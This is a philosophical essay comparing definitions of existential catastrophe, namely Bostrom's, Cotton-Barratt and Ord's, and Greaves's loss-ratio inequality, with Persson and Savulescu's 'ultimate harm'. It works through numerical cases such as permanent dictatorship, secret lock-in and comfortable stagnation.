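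A drawback of defining potential as expected value is that it departs from what people ordinarily mean by the word. A gifted student who never studies still has great potential, even though their prospects are poor. Convergence Analysis makes a similar distinction for humanity, which might keep its potential but never use it well. Under the expected-value definition, a humanity that is certain to waste its opportunities has already lost its potential.

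Assuming that humanity acts as well as it can would preserve the distinction. The lazy student still has potential, because studying would lead to success. Extinction still counts as a loss of potential, since dead people cannot improve the future. But a dictator is part of humanity, and the best thing a dictator could do is resign and hold free elections. Under this assumption, the regime would end quickly and the expected value of the future would stay close to 100. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes, including permanent dictatorships, are catastrophes because we do not expect humanity to act well. Assuming that it will act well excludes cases the definition was meant to cover.

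A defender of this reading could assume good behaviour only from people outside the regime. Suppose that perfectly organised resistance would raise the chance of overthrow from 1 percent to 5 percent. The expected value after the takeover would then be 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100, or 14.5, and the takeover would again count as an enormous loss. But it is hard to say who is outside the regime. A regime depends on conscripts, clerks and informers, many of whom are also its victims, and it would probably fall if they all refused to cooperate on the same day. Whether humanity still had most of its potential would therefore depend on whether we counted them as outsiders.

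Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, faces the same difficulty in asking whether AI systems permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Loosely following Ord, Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilization could realistically take. But a future can be possible and still be very unlikely. Carlsmith could jump out of a window, in the sense that nothing prevents it, but is not going to. In the same sense, a totalitarian regime or a powerful AI system could choose a wonderful future if it wanted to.

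If humanity's potential includes every future that is still possible, however unlikely, a takeover may destroy very little of it. If probability matters, we need to estimate how good a future we could expect before the takeover. Carlsmith notes that bad news, such as learning that the universe is smaller than we thought, could then qualify as an existential catastrophe. He does not try to settle whether probability should count.

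## Existential catastrophe as the loss of expected value

A definition that requires the permanent destruction of potential does not clearly cover a regime that people have only a slight chance of escaping. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore drop "permanent" and "potential", and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Under this definition, the takeover by such a regime counts even if people later escape.

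They add that if the hope of escape later disappears, humanity suffers a second existential catastrophe, because it loses most of the expected value it had left. Whether it loses that much depends on how bad the regime is. Suppose a free future is worth 100, and after the takeover people have a 1 percent chance of regaining it. If a permanently repressed future is worth 0.1, the end of hope reduces expected value from about 1.1 to 0.1, a loss of about 91 percent. If a repressed future is worth 10, expected value falls only from 10.9 to 10, and there is no second catastrophe. In both cases, the end of hope removes about 1 unit of expected value, while the takeover removed at least 89.

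By "value" Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean whatever we care about and want in the world. When they presented the definition online in 2015, one reader objected that it makes existential catastrophe depend on who is judging. The reader suggested that proof that the story of Jesus was a hoax would qualify for Christians, whereas whether humanity has gone extinct doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Cotton-Barratt and Ord replied that the concept ought to depend on a moral view, though not on any particular one. That seems right, and Bostrom's definition depends on one too. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both since seen some advantages in a purely descriptive definition, but the only such definitions in the literature are limited to extinction.

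Another reader worried about small chances of enormous value. Suppose humanity has a 1 percent chance of settling the galaxy, worth 10,000, and will otherwise have a pleasant future on Earth, worth 10. The expected value is 109.9. An event that rules out settling the galaxy reduces this to 10, a loss of 91 percent, even though there was a 99 percent chance that humanity would have stayed on Earth anyway. Someone replied that Bostrom had exactly this kind of case in mind, and that getting stuck on Earth should count as an existential catastrophe even if billions of people live well there.

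*Democratising Risk* describes definitions based on expected value as more abstract versions of Bostrom's "techno-utopian" one. This description fits the galaxy example only because of the value we assigned to the settled galaxy. If the settled galaxy were worth 20, the same event would remove only 1 percent of the expected value.

### Judging an event by what follows it

Greaves first defines an existential catastrophe ex post, without using probabilities, as an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She defines that value as the amount the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly.

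Specifying a painless extinction makes sense, because otherwise the baseline would vary with how people died. The definition includes humanity's effects on animals and excludes anything that would happen without us, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet. It also means we don't have to decide which futures are worth exactly zero. If a free future is worth 100 and extinction 0, the value of humanity's future is 100, and it is still 100 if we add 1,000 to both numbers.

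On this definition, helping somebody across the road is itself an existential catastrophe if it happens to lead to a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not obviously a problem, because it gives nobody a reason to stop helping.

We could try to avoid the odd result by counting only the harm that is part of the event itself. The 2004 Boxing Day tsunami would then count as a catastrophe, because people include its deaths when they speak of it, while the help at the roadside would only have caused one. Greaves rejects this approach because it would exclude the cases the concept is meant to cover. A coup that begins a permanent tyranny might last a week and kill only a few hundred people, with nearly all the harm coming in the thousands or millions of years that follow. Extinction is similar, since most of the loss comes after everyone has died.

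A better fix is to require that the event lead predictably to the loss, or at least that small changes in the circumstances would not have stopped it from doing so. But once predictability matters, Greaves thinks it may be more natural to define existential catastrophe in terms of expected value from the start.

The two approaches can give different results for real events. In the 2015 discussion, someone proposed the prehistoric eruption of the Toba supervolcano as a past existential catastrophe, on the theory that only about a thousand breeding pairs of humans survived it. If the theory is right and the eruption gave humanity a 90 percent chance of dying out, then ex ante it removed about 90 percent of the expected value of the future. But it was not an existential catastrophe ex post, because the survivors' descendants filled the Earth.

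### The inequality and the loss ratio

Greaves states the ex ante definition as an inequality. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E<sub>C</sub> its expected value on the supposition that event C happens, and E<sub>X</sub> its expected value on the supposition that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E<sub>C</sub> > α (E − E<sub>X</sub>)

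In words, C removes more than a fraction α of the expected value that extinction would remove. She suggests 90 percent for α but thinks 50 percent would also be reasonable. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, which she considers appropriate because the concept has no sharp boundary.

If extinction would be a loss, the bracket on the right is positive and we can divide both sides by it:

(E − E<sub>C</sub>) / (E − E<sub>X</sub>) > α

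We can call the left side the loss ratio of C. Suppose the future now has an expected value of 80 and extinction has a value of 0. A coup that would reduce the expected value to 20 has a loss ratio of 60/80, or 0.75, which makes it an existential catastrophe if α is 50 percent but not if α is 90 percent. Extinction always has a loss ratio of 1. A coup that would reduce the expected value to minus 40 has a ratio of 1.5, so it is 1.5 times as bad as extinction, and an event that improves the future has a negative ratio. The ratio does not depend on the scale. If we double every value and then add 1,000, the first coup takes the future from 1,160 to 1,040, extinction would take it to 1,000, and the ratio is still 0.75.

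Other writers use similar thresholds without a formula. *Against Maxipok*, a critique of Bostrom's rule, describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction, which suggests an α close to 1. One commenter on the paper counts any lock-in as an existential catastrophe if it leaves the future less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise have been. If extinction is worth 0, that is a loss ratio above 0.9.

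Any threshold can miss a large loss that happens in smaller steps. A government might abolish free elections, then independent courts, then private communication, with each step removing 40 percent of the remaining expected value. Expected value would fall from 100 to 60, then 36, then 21.6. Each step has a loss ratio of 0.4, so none is an existential catastrophe even with α at 50 percent, although together they remove 78.4 percent. We could treat all three as a single event, but people living through the first step would not know that two more were coming.

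*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues more broadly against relying on a threshold, because once we include catastrophes that people survive, we have little reason to care only about drastic losses. It recommends attention to "grand challenges", where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. By that standard, each of the government's three steps matters enormously. The loss ratio is useful at any size, and α only determines which losses are called "existential catastrophes".

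### When the news is as bad as the event

An event can change expected value only by changing probabilities, so we need to know which kind of probability is involved. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a particular person's evidence at a particular time supports each possible future.

The obvious method, comparing that person's probabilities before and after the event, fails in several ways. After extinction, nobody is left whose probabilities could have fallen. A regime might also make itself permanent so secretly that people rationally went on expecting to be free within a few years. If they received proof a decade later, their probabilities would collapse then, even though nothing about the regime had changed. Using people's actual opinions would be even worse, since someone might lose all hope for humanity because of a bad day or, in Greaves's example,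 a tingle in the little finger.

She therefore asks what the probabilities become when we suppose that the event happens, whether or not anybody notices it. We can suppose this in two ways, by conditioning or by counterfactual imaging.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses a coin of unknown bias to show why evidence and influence are different. The coin lands heads either 90 percent of the time or 10 percent of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Before any toss, the probability that the second toss will land heads is 50 percent. If we learn that the first toss landed heads, the coin is probably biased toward heads, and the probability for the second toss rises to 82 percent. This is conditioning, in which we treat an event as something we have learned and revise our view of everything it is evidence about.

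But the first toss does not influence the second. Counterfactual imaging is a way to work out what would happen if the first toss landed heads, and it leaves the probability for the second toss at 50 percent. It moves the probability of each possible world where the event does not happen to the worlds that would have resulted if it had. As *Decision and foreknowledge* explains, an imaging function takes a possible world and returns the probabilities of what an act would tend to bring about there. Anything the act does not influence, such as the bias of the coin, stays the same.

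Greaves applies both methods to a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. People organise a resistance and hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Powerful AI technology has already made the dictatorship permanent, but at first only its inner core knows this, and the rest of humanity finds out later.

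Suppose that, on the evidence people have before the discovery, the probability of lock-in is 0.2. A locked-in future is worth 2, an unlocked one 80, and extinction 0. The expected value is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 80, or 64.4. The discovery consists of leaked recordings of the inner core that remove all doubt.

| | Probability of lock-in | Expected value | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | 0.2 | 64.4 | – |
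| Conditioning on the leak | 1 | 2 | 0.97 |
| Imaging on the leak | 0.2 | 64.4 | 0 |

Conditioning classifies the leak as an existential catastrophe and gives it almost the same score as extinction. This seems wrong, because the leak did not do anything to the regime. Imaging gives the more natural answer. It moves the probability of worlds with lock-in to worlds where lock-in is real and the recordings are genuine, and the probability of worlds without lock-in to worlds where the regime is still vulnerable and the recordings are convincing fakes. The probability of lock-in therefore stays at 0.2.

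This works only if the event is that people receive compelling evidence, which could be misleading. Greaves first describes it as humanity "discovering" that lock-in has occurred, and nobody can discover something false. If we suppose a discovery in that strict sense, we also suppose that the regime is permanent, so imaging gives 2, as conditioning does.

Some bad news is still harmful under imaging. Suppose fake recordings would persuade the resistance to disband, so that an unlocked future would be worth 30 instead of 80. The expected value after imaging is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 30, or 24.4, and the leak has a loss ratio of 0.62. With α at 50 percent, the leak is an existential catastrophe because of what people do in response to it.

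Readers of the 2015 report feared that the verdict conditioning gives would encourage people to keep expected value high by refusing to look into existential risks. Greaves doubts that it would misdirect anyone's efforts, because there is probably no way to make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. In the same example, an investigation that was certain to reveal the truth would have a 0.2 chance of leaving people with an expected value of 2 and a 0.8 chance of leaving them with 80. The average is 64.4, which is what they have if they never look. They could try to suppress only the bad news, but if they knew they were doing that, an absence of bad news would no longer reassure them. Greaves would still rather say that the leak is evidence of a catastrophe but not itself a catastrophe, and imaging lets her say so.

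The same two methods give different answers to Newcomb's problem, and philosophers disagree about which answer is right. You can take a sealed box alone or with a visible thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the sealed box if she expected you to take only that, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Conditioning favours taking one box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Imaging favours taking both, because your choice cannot change what is already in the box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. No similar argument supports calling the leak a catastrophe, because people who never hear about the lock-in are no freer than people who do. Someone could therefore take one box and still agree with Greaves about the leak.

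A harder problem for her view is that the result depends on how we describe the event. She thinks the catastrophe in this story is the takeover. Suppose a free future was certain beforehand and worth 100. If the event is that a dictatorship takes over, and the chance of lock-in given the evidence is 0.2, expected value falls to 64.4. The loss ratio is about 0.36, too low for either value of α. If the event is that a dictatorship takes over with technology that makes it permanent, expected value falls to 2 and the loss ratio is 0.98. She gets the verdict she wants only with the second description, which nobody outside the inner core could have given.

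### Catastrophes that people already know about

Evidential probabilities cause a different problem once a catastrophe is common knowledge. Greaves imagines that a permanent totalitarian lock-in occurred in 2010, that everyone has known about it since, and that somebody asks in 2023 whether it was an existential catastrophe. The evidence in 2023 already includes the lock-in, so supposing that it happened removes no expected value.

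Philosophers of science call this the problem of old evidence. On the standard Bayesian account, evidence supports a theory if it raises the theory's probability. But Eells explains in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* that this seems to imply that facts people already know cannot support a new theory. Astronomers had known about an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it, yet everyone thinks the drift supports his theory. Greaves argues that the old-evidence problem must have some solution, and that a similar one will probably work for old catastrophes.

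She also offers a more direct answer, which is to use the probabilities from before the event. In 2023, we would measure the loss against the expected value given what people knew in 2009. This works well if the lock-in came as a surprise. But suppose that by 2009 it was already 99 percent likely. If a free future is worth 100 and a locked-in one is worth 2, the expected value was only 2.98. The lock-in reduced it to 2, a loss ratio of about 0.33.

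So a takeover that everyone expects may not be an existential catastrophe when it happens. Greaves accepts results of this kind, since an almost certain outcome is close to the status quo. We can still say that a catastrophe occurred, but it occurred earlier, when something made the takeover so likely. That fits Ord's practice of dating a slow catastrophe to its point of no return. Extinction, by contrast, is the benchmark, so it scores 1 however long people have expected it.

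### Objective chances

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had hoped to avoid these difficulties by using objective probabilities. They explained in the 2015 discussion that they had chosen these so that learning about a disaster would not itself count as a disaster. If a comet is on course to hit the Earth, for instance, the objective probability of a collision is already high before any astronomer sees the comet.

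On the definition Greaves works out, an existential catastrophe occurs between two dates if the expected value of the future, calculated from the objective chances, falls by a large enough fraction between them. In the secret lock-in case, the chance that the dictatorship will last is close to 1 as soon as it has the technology. Expected value therefore falls from 100 to about 2 at the takeover and stays there when people find out. Because the definition compares dates, it doesn't require choosing between descriptions of the takeover. It also covers past catastrophes, since a fall in expected value between 2009 and 2011 is still a fact in 2023.

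It is hard to say where these chances come from. They cannot come from fundamental physics if its laws are deterministic, because the actual future would then have had a chance of 1 all along. Expected value would never change, and there could be no existential catastrophes. Greaves replies that theories about larger things have chances of their own. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads even in a deterministic universe. President Kennedy was likewise talking about larger things when he put the chance of all-out war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even.

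But there are many such theories, from chemistry to psychology and political science, and they may give different chances. A political scientist who knows how long dictatorships usually last might give this one a 30 percent chance of falling within ten years. An engineer who has studied its surveillance system might say 1 percent. One of the 2015 report's two authors suggested imagining an outside observer who is well but not perfectly informed, but we still have to decide how much that observer knows about the surveillance system.

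Greaves thinks that one level of description might be the right one, or that existential catastrophe might be relative to a level. She leans towards evidential probabilities with imaging because they seem less complicated, but she allows that someone who worries more about old catastrophes could reasonably choose chances. Chances seem to work better for secret repression, since they put the catastrophe at the takeover without depending on how we describe it.

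### Brief suffering and the case for permanence

None of these versions requires the loss to last. Greaves tests this with "Short-lived astronomical suffering", a case she admits is unrealistic. A powerful sadist creates more people this century than are expected to live from 2200 onwards, and all of them suffer torture throughout their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal.

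Suppose the future would otherwise be worth 100, and the tortured lives are worth minus 100 in total. The sadist's crime reduces the value of the future to 0, so it has a loss ratio of 1, the same as extinction. With twice as many victims, the loss ratio would be 2.

Greaves is inclined to exclude the case, and her preferred definition does so by requiring that the loss be permanent. She wants the term to direct attention to the existential catastrophes that people worry about, all of which lower welfare across the whole of the future. This is no reason to think the torture is less bad. Someone choosing between stopping the sadist and stopping a permanent takeover would still need to compare their loss ratios, and adding permanence to the definition does not change those.

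In one sense every loss is permanent, because it will always be true that the sadist's victims suffered. Greaves distinguishes a second sense, in which we consider at each date the value of the future from that date onwards. In this sense the loss ends in 2200, because from then on the future is as good as it would have been anyway.

We can apply the condition to what was foreseeable at the takeover. If we applied it to what actually happened, the original problem with escape would return, since a takeover that people later reverse does not cause a permanent loss. If the regime will probably last, the takeover lowers the expected value of the future from 2200 onwards, from 2300 onwards, and from every later date while humanity could still exist. This is true of the outlook at the takeover even if people escape by luck in 2250.

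In an online commentary on Greaves, one reader welcomes permanence for a different reason. Human extinction might be only a temporary loss if another intelligent species evolved afterwards. The reader estimates that if an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs wiped us out, the chance of a permanent loss would be about 0.05 percent. The reader assumes that intelligent life would have a billion years to return and would take 132 million years on average, so the chance that it never returns is e<sup>−1000/132</sup>.

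That waiting time is very hard to defend. Before the dinosaurs died out, animals had lived on land for more than 300 million years without producing a species that built cities. With an average wait of two billion years, the chance that intelligent life never returned would be about 61 percent. But the reader is right that the end of our species can differ from the benchmark X. Since Greaves counts suitable successors as part of humanity, the extinction of *Homo sapiens* could have a loss ratio well below 1 if such successors were likely to evolve.

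Expected value can also rise suddenly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases it an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the unexpected happy turn in a fairy tale. The origin of life may have been one. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and a repressed one 10, and people overthrow a regime that they had a 1 percent chance of escaping. Expected value jumps from 10.9 to 100. The revolt was an existential eucatastrophe, and the takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe even though people later escaped it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the chance of an existential eucatastrophe "existential hope". Greaves points out that the same actions often reduce existential risk and increase existential hope. If a free future and a repressed one are about equally likely, anything that makes the free one more likely does both.

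### If extinction is not bad

All of this uses extinction as the standard of comparison, and Greaves states explicitly that this standard picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad. Some people deny that it is, for example because they think humans harm other animals more than they benefit themselves.

The inequality gives strange results if they are right. Suppose the future has an expected value of 1 and extinction is worth 0. With α at 90 percent, any event that removes more than 0.9 is an existential catastrophe, although the same loss would hardly matter to someone who expected a future worth 100. If the future and extinction are both worth 0, the loss ratio is undefined, and the original inequality classifies every loss, however small, as an existential catastrophe.

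The result is absurd if extinction would be an improvement. Suppose the future is worth minus 10 and extinction is worth 0. The right side of the inequality is then 0.9 × (−10 − 0), or minus 9. An event that changes nothing removes 0, which is greater than minus 9, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. An event that improves the future by 5 removes minus 5, so it also counts. Extinction removes minus 10, which is less than minus 9, so it is one of the few events that don't count.

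Someone with this view needs a different yardstick to call a permanent dictatorship a catastrophe. Greaves suggests that if extinction is acceptable because it would prevent harm to animals, we could measure losses against the value of human lives alone. Suppose those lives are worth 100 and the harm to animals is worth minus 110. The future as a whole is worth minus 10, but we would measure losses against 100. A dictatorship that removed 95 units of human welfare and treated animals no differently would then be a 95 percent loss. If it also abolished factory farming, preventing most of the harm to animals, the total might be better than before, and we would have to decide whether to count that gain in the dictatorship's favour. People who think extinction is acceptable for other reasons would need other yardsticks, which Greaves leaves open.

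## Whether the two terms mean the same thing

Ultimate harm and existential catastrophe overlap, but neither implies the other. A nuclear war that left the Earth lifeless tomorrow would be both. If people already lived well on other planets, the end of life on Earth could be ultimate harm without being an existential catastrophe. A permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe but not ultimate harm.

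### Seven cases

The table applies the definitions to seven cases. The assumed values are 100 for a free future, 0 for extinction, 5 for a permanent dictatorship under which lives are barely worth living, and minus 50 for one under which lives are not worth living. The percentages are loss ratios.

"Potential" here means the best future still possible. If it meant expected value, the last two columns would be identical. This reading is close to Ord's own. The online essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes him as understanding potential in terms of "the set of all possible futures that remain open to us".

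| Case | Ultimate harm? | Lost potential? | Lost expected value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, but animals go on having worthwhile lives | Only if "life" means human life | Yes | Yes (100%) |
| A disaster sterilizes the Earth after flourishing colonies exist elsewhere | Yes | No | No (10%) |
| Permanent comfortable stagnation | No | Yes, if far better futures were open | Only if far better futures were likely enough |
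| Permanent dictatorship, lives barely worth living | No | Yes | Yes (95%) |
| Permanent dictatorship, lives not worth living | Yes, if there are no exceptions | Yes | Yes (150%) |
| The same, with a 1 percent chance of overthrow | No | No | Yes (148.5%) |
| Flourishing successors replace us | No, unless only *Homo sapiens* counts | No | No |

### Where the life is, and whose it is

Suppose ten billion people live on Earth and ninety billion live equally well on other planets when a disaster sterilizes the Earth. The disaster kills ten billion people and makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever, so it is ultimate harm. But 90 percent of humanity's future remains, and the survivors can still achieve almost anything that humans ever could, so it is not an existential catastrophe.

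The result is less clear if the only colony is a settlement of a million people on Mars. If the settlement has a 30 percent chance of growing into a civilization as good as the one the Earth would have had, and will otherwise soon die out, expected value falls from 100 to 30, a loss ratio of 0.7. That meets a threshold of 50 percent but not one of 90 percent.

Unrelated aliens would make no difference, because Greaves is interested in how much value the event removes, not in what share of the universe's value is left. Persson and Savulescu could avoid the difficulty by replacing "on this planet" with something like "for us and our descendants", since their argument doesn't seem to depend on the planet.

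It is harder to say how Persson and Savulescu should account for animals. If "life" means all sentient life, a few elephants that live well would be enough to prevent ultimate harm, even if the animal world as a whole contained far more misery than happiness. Persson and Savulescu may think it does, since in 2024 they accepted MacAskill's "fairly pessimistic" assessment of animals' lives overall.

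In the same 2024 paper, Persson and Savulescu say that the end of civilization would rule out worthwhile life for the rest of the future. Elephants do not need civilization, so they must have been thinking of humans there. They had already said that they would consider only humans for simplicity. The human reading therefore seems to fit most of what they say, though they never officially adopt it.

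The survival of other animals makes little difference to whether human extinction is an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks human extinction would plausibly remove much more expected value than the extinction of any other species, partly because only humans have any realistic prospect of settling other planets. The loss ratio of human extinction is 1 in any case, because the benchmark is a world in which humans have died out and the other animals have not.

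Nonhuman suffering can also make a future an existential catastrophe, even when humans are doing well. *Venn diagrams* gives the example of people deciding to lock in vast nonhuman suffering. Its author thinks such a future would quite likely not be close to the best one possible. The humans in it might have excellent lives, in which case there would be no ultimate harm. Whether most of humanity's potential would be lost depends on how we weigh suffering against happiness. The essay quotes the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with extreme suffering, which imagines a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness easily outweighs the suffering could regard that universe as fulfilling humanity's potential.

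Flourishing successors raise the question of whether the lives that count have to be human. *Venn diagrams* does not count humanity as extinct if it is replaced by descendants we would be happy to see take our place, such as emulations of human brains running on computers. Persson and Savulescu do not discuss successors when they define ultimate harm. But Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, list Persson among the philosophers who think it would be desirable to create "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ours. It would be odd for Persson to hold that a world full of such beings contained no worthwhile life.

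Neither term's definition depends on how the replacement happens. If the successors killed eight billion people and then had a future as good as ours would have been, humanity, in the broad sense that includes them, would have lost hardly any of its potential. Rakić and Ćirković even say that morally enhanced post-persons would be justified in obliterating us, since by definition they make better moral judgments than we do. But someone can judge better than we do in general and still be wrong about killing us. Killing eight billion people would be a terrible crime whether or not it deprived humanity of its future.

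### A fixed bar and a lost fraction

Ultimate harm depends only on whether any worthwhile life remains possible, while existential catastrophe depends on how much worse the future has become. If a dictatorship left life barely worth living and so destroyed 95 percent of the future's value, it would be an existential catastrophe but not ultimate harm.

Persson and Savulescu's definition of ultimate harm excludes some of the outcomes they fear most. In 2024 they warned that weapons of mass destruction could damage civilization so badly that life for the survivors would be "barely worth living", and in the next sentence they wrote of hell breaking loose. This would not be ultimate harm by their definition, because lives that are barely worth living are still worth living.

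A small difference in value around the neutral level can determine whether a regime causes ultimate harm. Suppose the whole future would be worth 1 under one regime, with every life slightly better than non-existence, and minus 1 under a harsher regime, with every life slightly worse. Only the harsher regime causes ultimate harm, though the loss ratios are nearly the same, at 0.99 and 1.01. The neutral level matters morally because it determines whether a regime's future is better or worse than extinction. But it would be hard to defend a policy that treated the harsher regime as the worst of all disasters and the other as a lesser problem.

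Comfortable stagnation is never ultimate harm, because people live well in it. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on what else could have happened. Suppose stagnation is worth 10 and the best possible future is worth 1,000. If humanity had an even chance of each, the expected value was 505, and getting stuck removes 98 percent of it. If the best future had only one chance in a thousand, the expected value was 10.99, and getting stuck removes only 9 percent. In both cases, the value of the best future still possible falls by 99 percent. This is why the table gives different answers for potential and expected value.

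Humanity could also lose nearly everything it might have achieved simply by never getting round to developing further, and there may then be no event to call an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests that founding the first self-sufficient settlement in space is naturally an event, while never founding one is not. A world government's permanent ban on new technology would be different, because it would be an event that made a better future much less likely.

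The two terms also differ in what kinds of value they cover. Ultimate harm concerns worthwhile life, and whether a life is worthwhile depends on how good it is for whoever lives it. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of other kinds of value could be an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks knowledge and art matter for their own sake could therefore say that a regime had destroyed most of the future's value by ending both, even if everyone under it was content.

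Neither definition requires the loss to be large in absolute terms. If the Earth were going to become uninhabitable in one year and nobody could leave, setting off a bomb that killed everyone now would meet the literal definition of ultimate harm. Its loss ratio would be 1, although it would remove only one year of life. Both terms describe enormous losses today because humanity could still have an enormous future.

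### Impossible and improbable

A 1 percent chance of overthrow barely improves the prospects of people whose lives under a dictatorship are not worth living. It raises the expected value after the takeover from −50 to 0.99 × (−50) + 0.01 × 100 = −48.5, and lowers the loss ratio from 1.5 to 1.485. But that chance makes worthwhile life possible, so the takeover no longer counts as ultimate harm.

Ultimate harm might never happen if it requires worthwhile life to be strictly impossible. Greaves's point that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity after extinction applies here too, because worthwhile life would still be possible. Persson and Savulescu presumably mean that worthwhile life is impossible for practical purposes, but any probability cut-off for this would make tiny changes in probability matter far too much, as a cut-off does for potential.

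It might be better to replace "forever impossible" with "never happens again". The takeover would then be ultimate harm if people never escaped, and at the time it would carry a 99 percent risk of ultimate harm. That is a sensible way to talk about the case. Whether ultimate harm had occurred would depend on what happened later, so nobody living under the regime could be certain that it had.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same distinction between an outcome and its probability. They point out that a low chance of survival is not extinction, and that a low chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible. Greaves would agree about extinction. But on her preferred definition, a takeover that leaves a 1 percent chance of escape is an existential catastrophe, because it has already removed most of the expected value. Sienicki and Sienicki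 would say it only carries a high risk of one. All three would want to prevent the takeover, but someone who combined figures based on the two definitions would count some events twice and miss others.

### What would make the terms coincide

The terms would pick out the same events if four conditions held:

- Nobody who matters lives anywhere but the Earth, or ever will.
- Both terms count the same beings, so that surviving animals and successors either matter for both or for neither.
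- Every disaster either leaves most of the value of the future intact or leaves no worthwhile life at all.
- Nobody has to deal with small chances of recovery, because every loss is either certain to last or certain to end.

The last two conditions are the least realistic and the ones that matter for repression. They exclude dictatorships under which people have tolerable lives or some chance of overthrowing the regime.

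The connection is much closer in one direction. Any ultimate harm is also an existential catastrophe if we assume that the future is worth having, that nobody will live away from the Earth, and that both terms count humans and their successors but not other animals. This is because an ultimate harm would then leave either no lives or only lives that are not worth living, which is at least as bad as extinction. These assumptions are reasonable for a disaster that happened tomorrow, except perhaps the one about animals.

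In a note, Rakić and Ćirković call ultimate harm equivalent to the adverse outcome of "some" existential risks, and they set aside the finer differences as irrelevant to their study. Setting those differences aside works for the engineered viruses and asteroids they discuss at the beginning, which threaten to kill everyone.

Rakić and Ćirković's use of the two terms works less well when they turn to totalitarianism. They argue that totalitarian rule and compulsory moral enhancement both inflict a degree of "existential (possibly ultimate) harm" because freedom is essential to being human. But under Persson and Savulescu's definition, a totalitarian state does not cause ultimate harm if anyone in it has a life worth living. Under Bostrom's definition, which Rakić and Ćirković adopt, a loss of freedom counts as existential only if it is permanent and destroys most of humanity's potential. They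 call threats to freedom existential risks without requiring either condition.

Their argument also depends on distinguishing extinction from totalitarianism, and calling both "existential harm" would blur that distinction. They worry that the surveillance needed to stop someone making a virus in a basement could lead to totalitarianism, and they recommend voluntary enhancement as a way to avoid both outcomes. They also say that totalitarianism does less harm than extinction.

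### Whether one term should cover both

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a single term should not cover both extinction and bad societies. They point out that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes both a nuclear war that kills everyone soon and a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without much new technology. They think many people would find it unintuitive to treat the two as morally equivalent.

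A defender of the term can correctly reply that outcomes in the same class need not be equally bad, but this does not fully answer the objection, because Bostrom calls the other classes comparable in seriousness to extinction. If a class contains outcomes that people would rank very differently, knowing its total probability does little to help them decide what to do. Cremer and Kemp note that journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe as a 1 in 6 chance of extinction. Ord's figure also includes catastrophes that people survive.

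Cremer and Kemp also argue that the broad definitions hide value judgments behind neutral-sounding words such as "potential" and "value." *The Precipice* treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but they say it does not explain why. Someone who cares most about equality or virtue might think such a life fulfilled humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's open commitment to advanced technology in this respect, because readers can see it and reject it.

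Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from existential risks and only then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what kind of future to aim for. Cremer and Kemp think this is the wrong order because we cannot tell what threatens our potential until we know what our potential is. They consider the reply that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would rule out many plausibly good options. They accept that most people could agree to avoid extinction but expect much more disagreement about everything else.

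They also complain that the definitions are too vague for careful risk assessment, because the definitions don't specify how much potential must be lost or how likely it must be that the loss is permanent. Greaves's later work partly addresses this by using α to set the size of the loss and expected value to account for uncertainty about how long a regime will last. But a more precise formula cannot settle whether comfortable stagnation is an existential catastrophe, because two people who agree on α and on every probability can still disagree about how good that stagnation is.

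Cremer and Kemp recommend dividing the subject into four:

- extinction ethics, which asks how good or bad extinction would be;
- existential ethics, which compares different kinds of society and future;
- the study of what causes global catastrophes;
- the study of what could cause human extinction.

They think the last two suit scientific risk analysis, while the others are mainly philosophical. They allow some overlap, since deciding whether a safety measure is proportionate, for instance, requires a view about what kind of society it would create.

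Separating science from ethics is sensible, but extinction and repression each raise both scientific and ethical questions. We can define a permanent dictatorship without saying how bad it is, for example as a government that rules the whole world, allows no opposition and never loses power. A political scientist could then estimate its probability without deciding whether it would be better or worse than extinction. Greaves similarly suggests keeping existential catastrophe as an evaluative concept and using it to choose which events, such as lock-in involving AI, deserve separate, less evaluative study.

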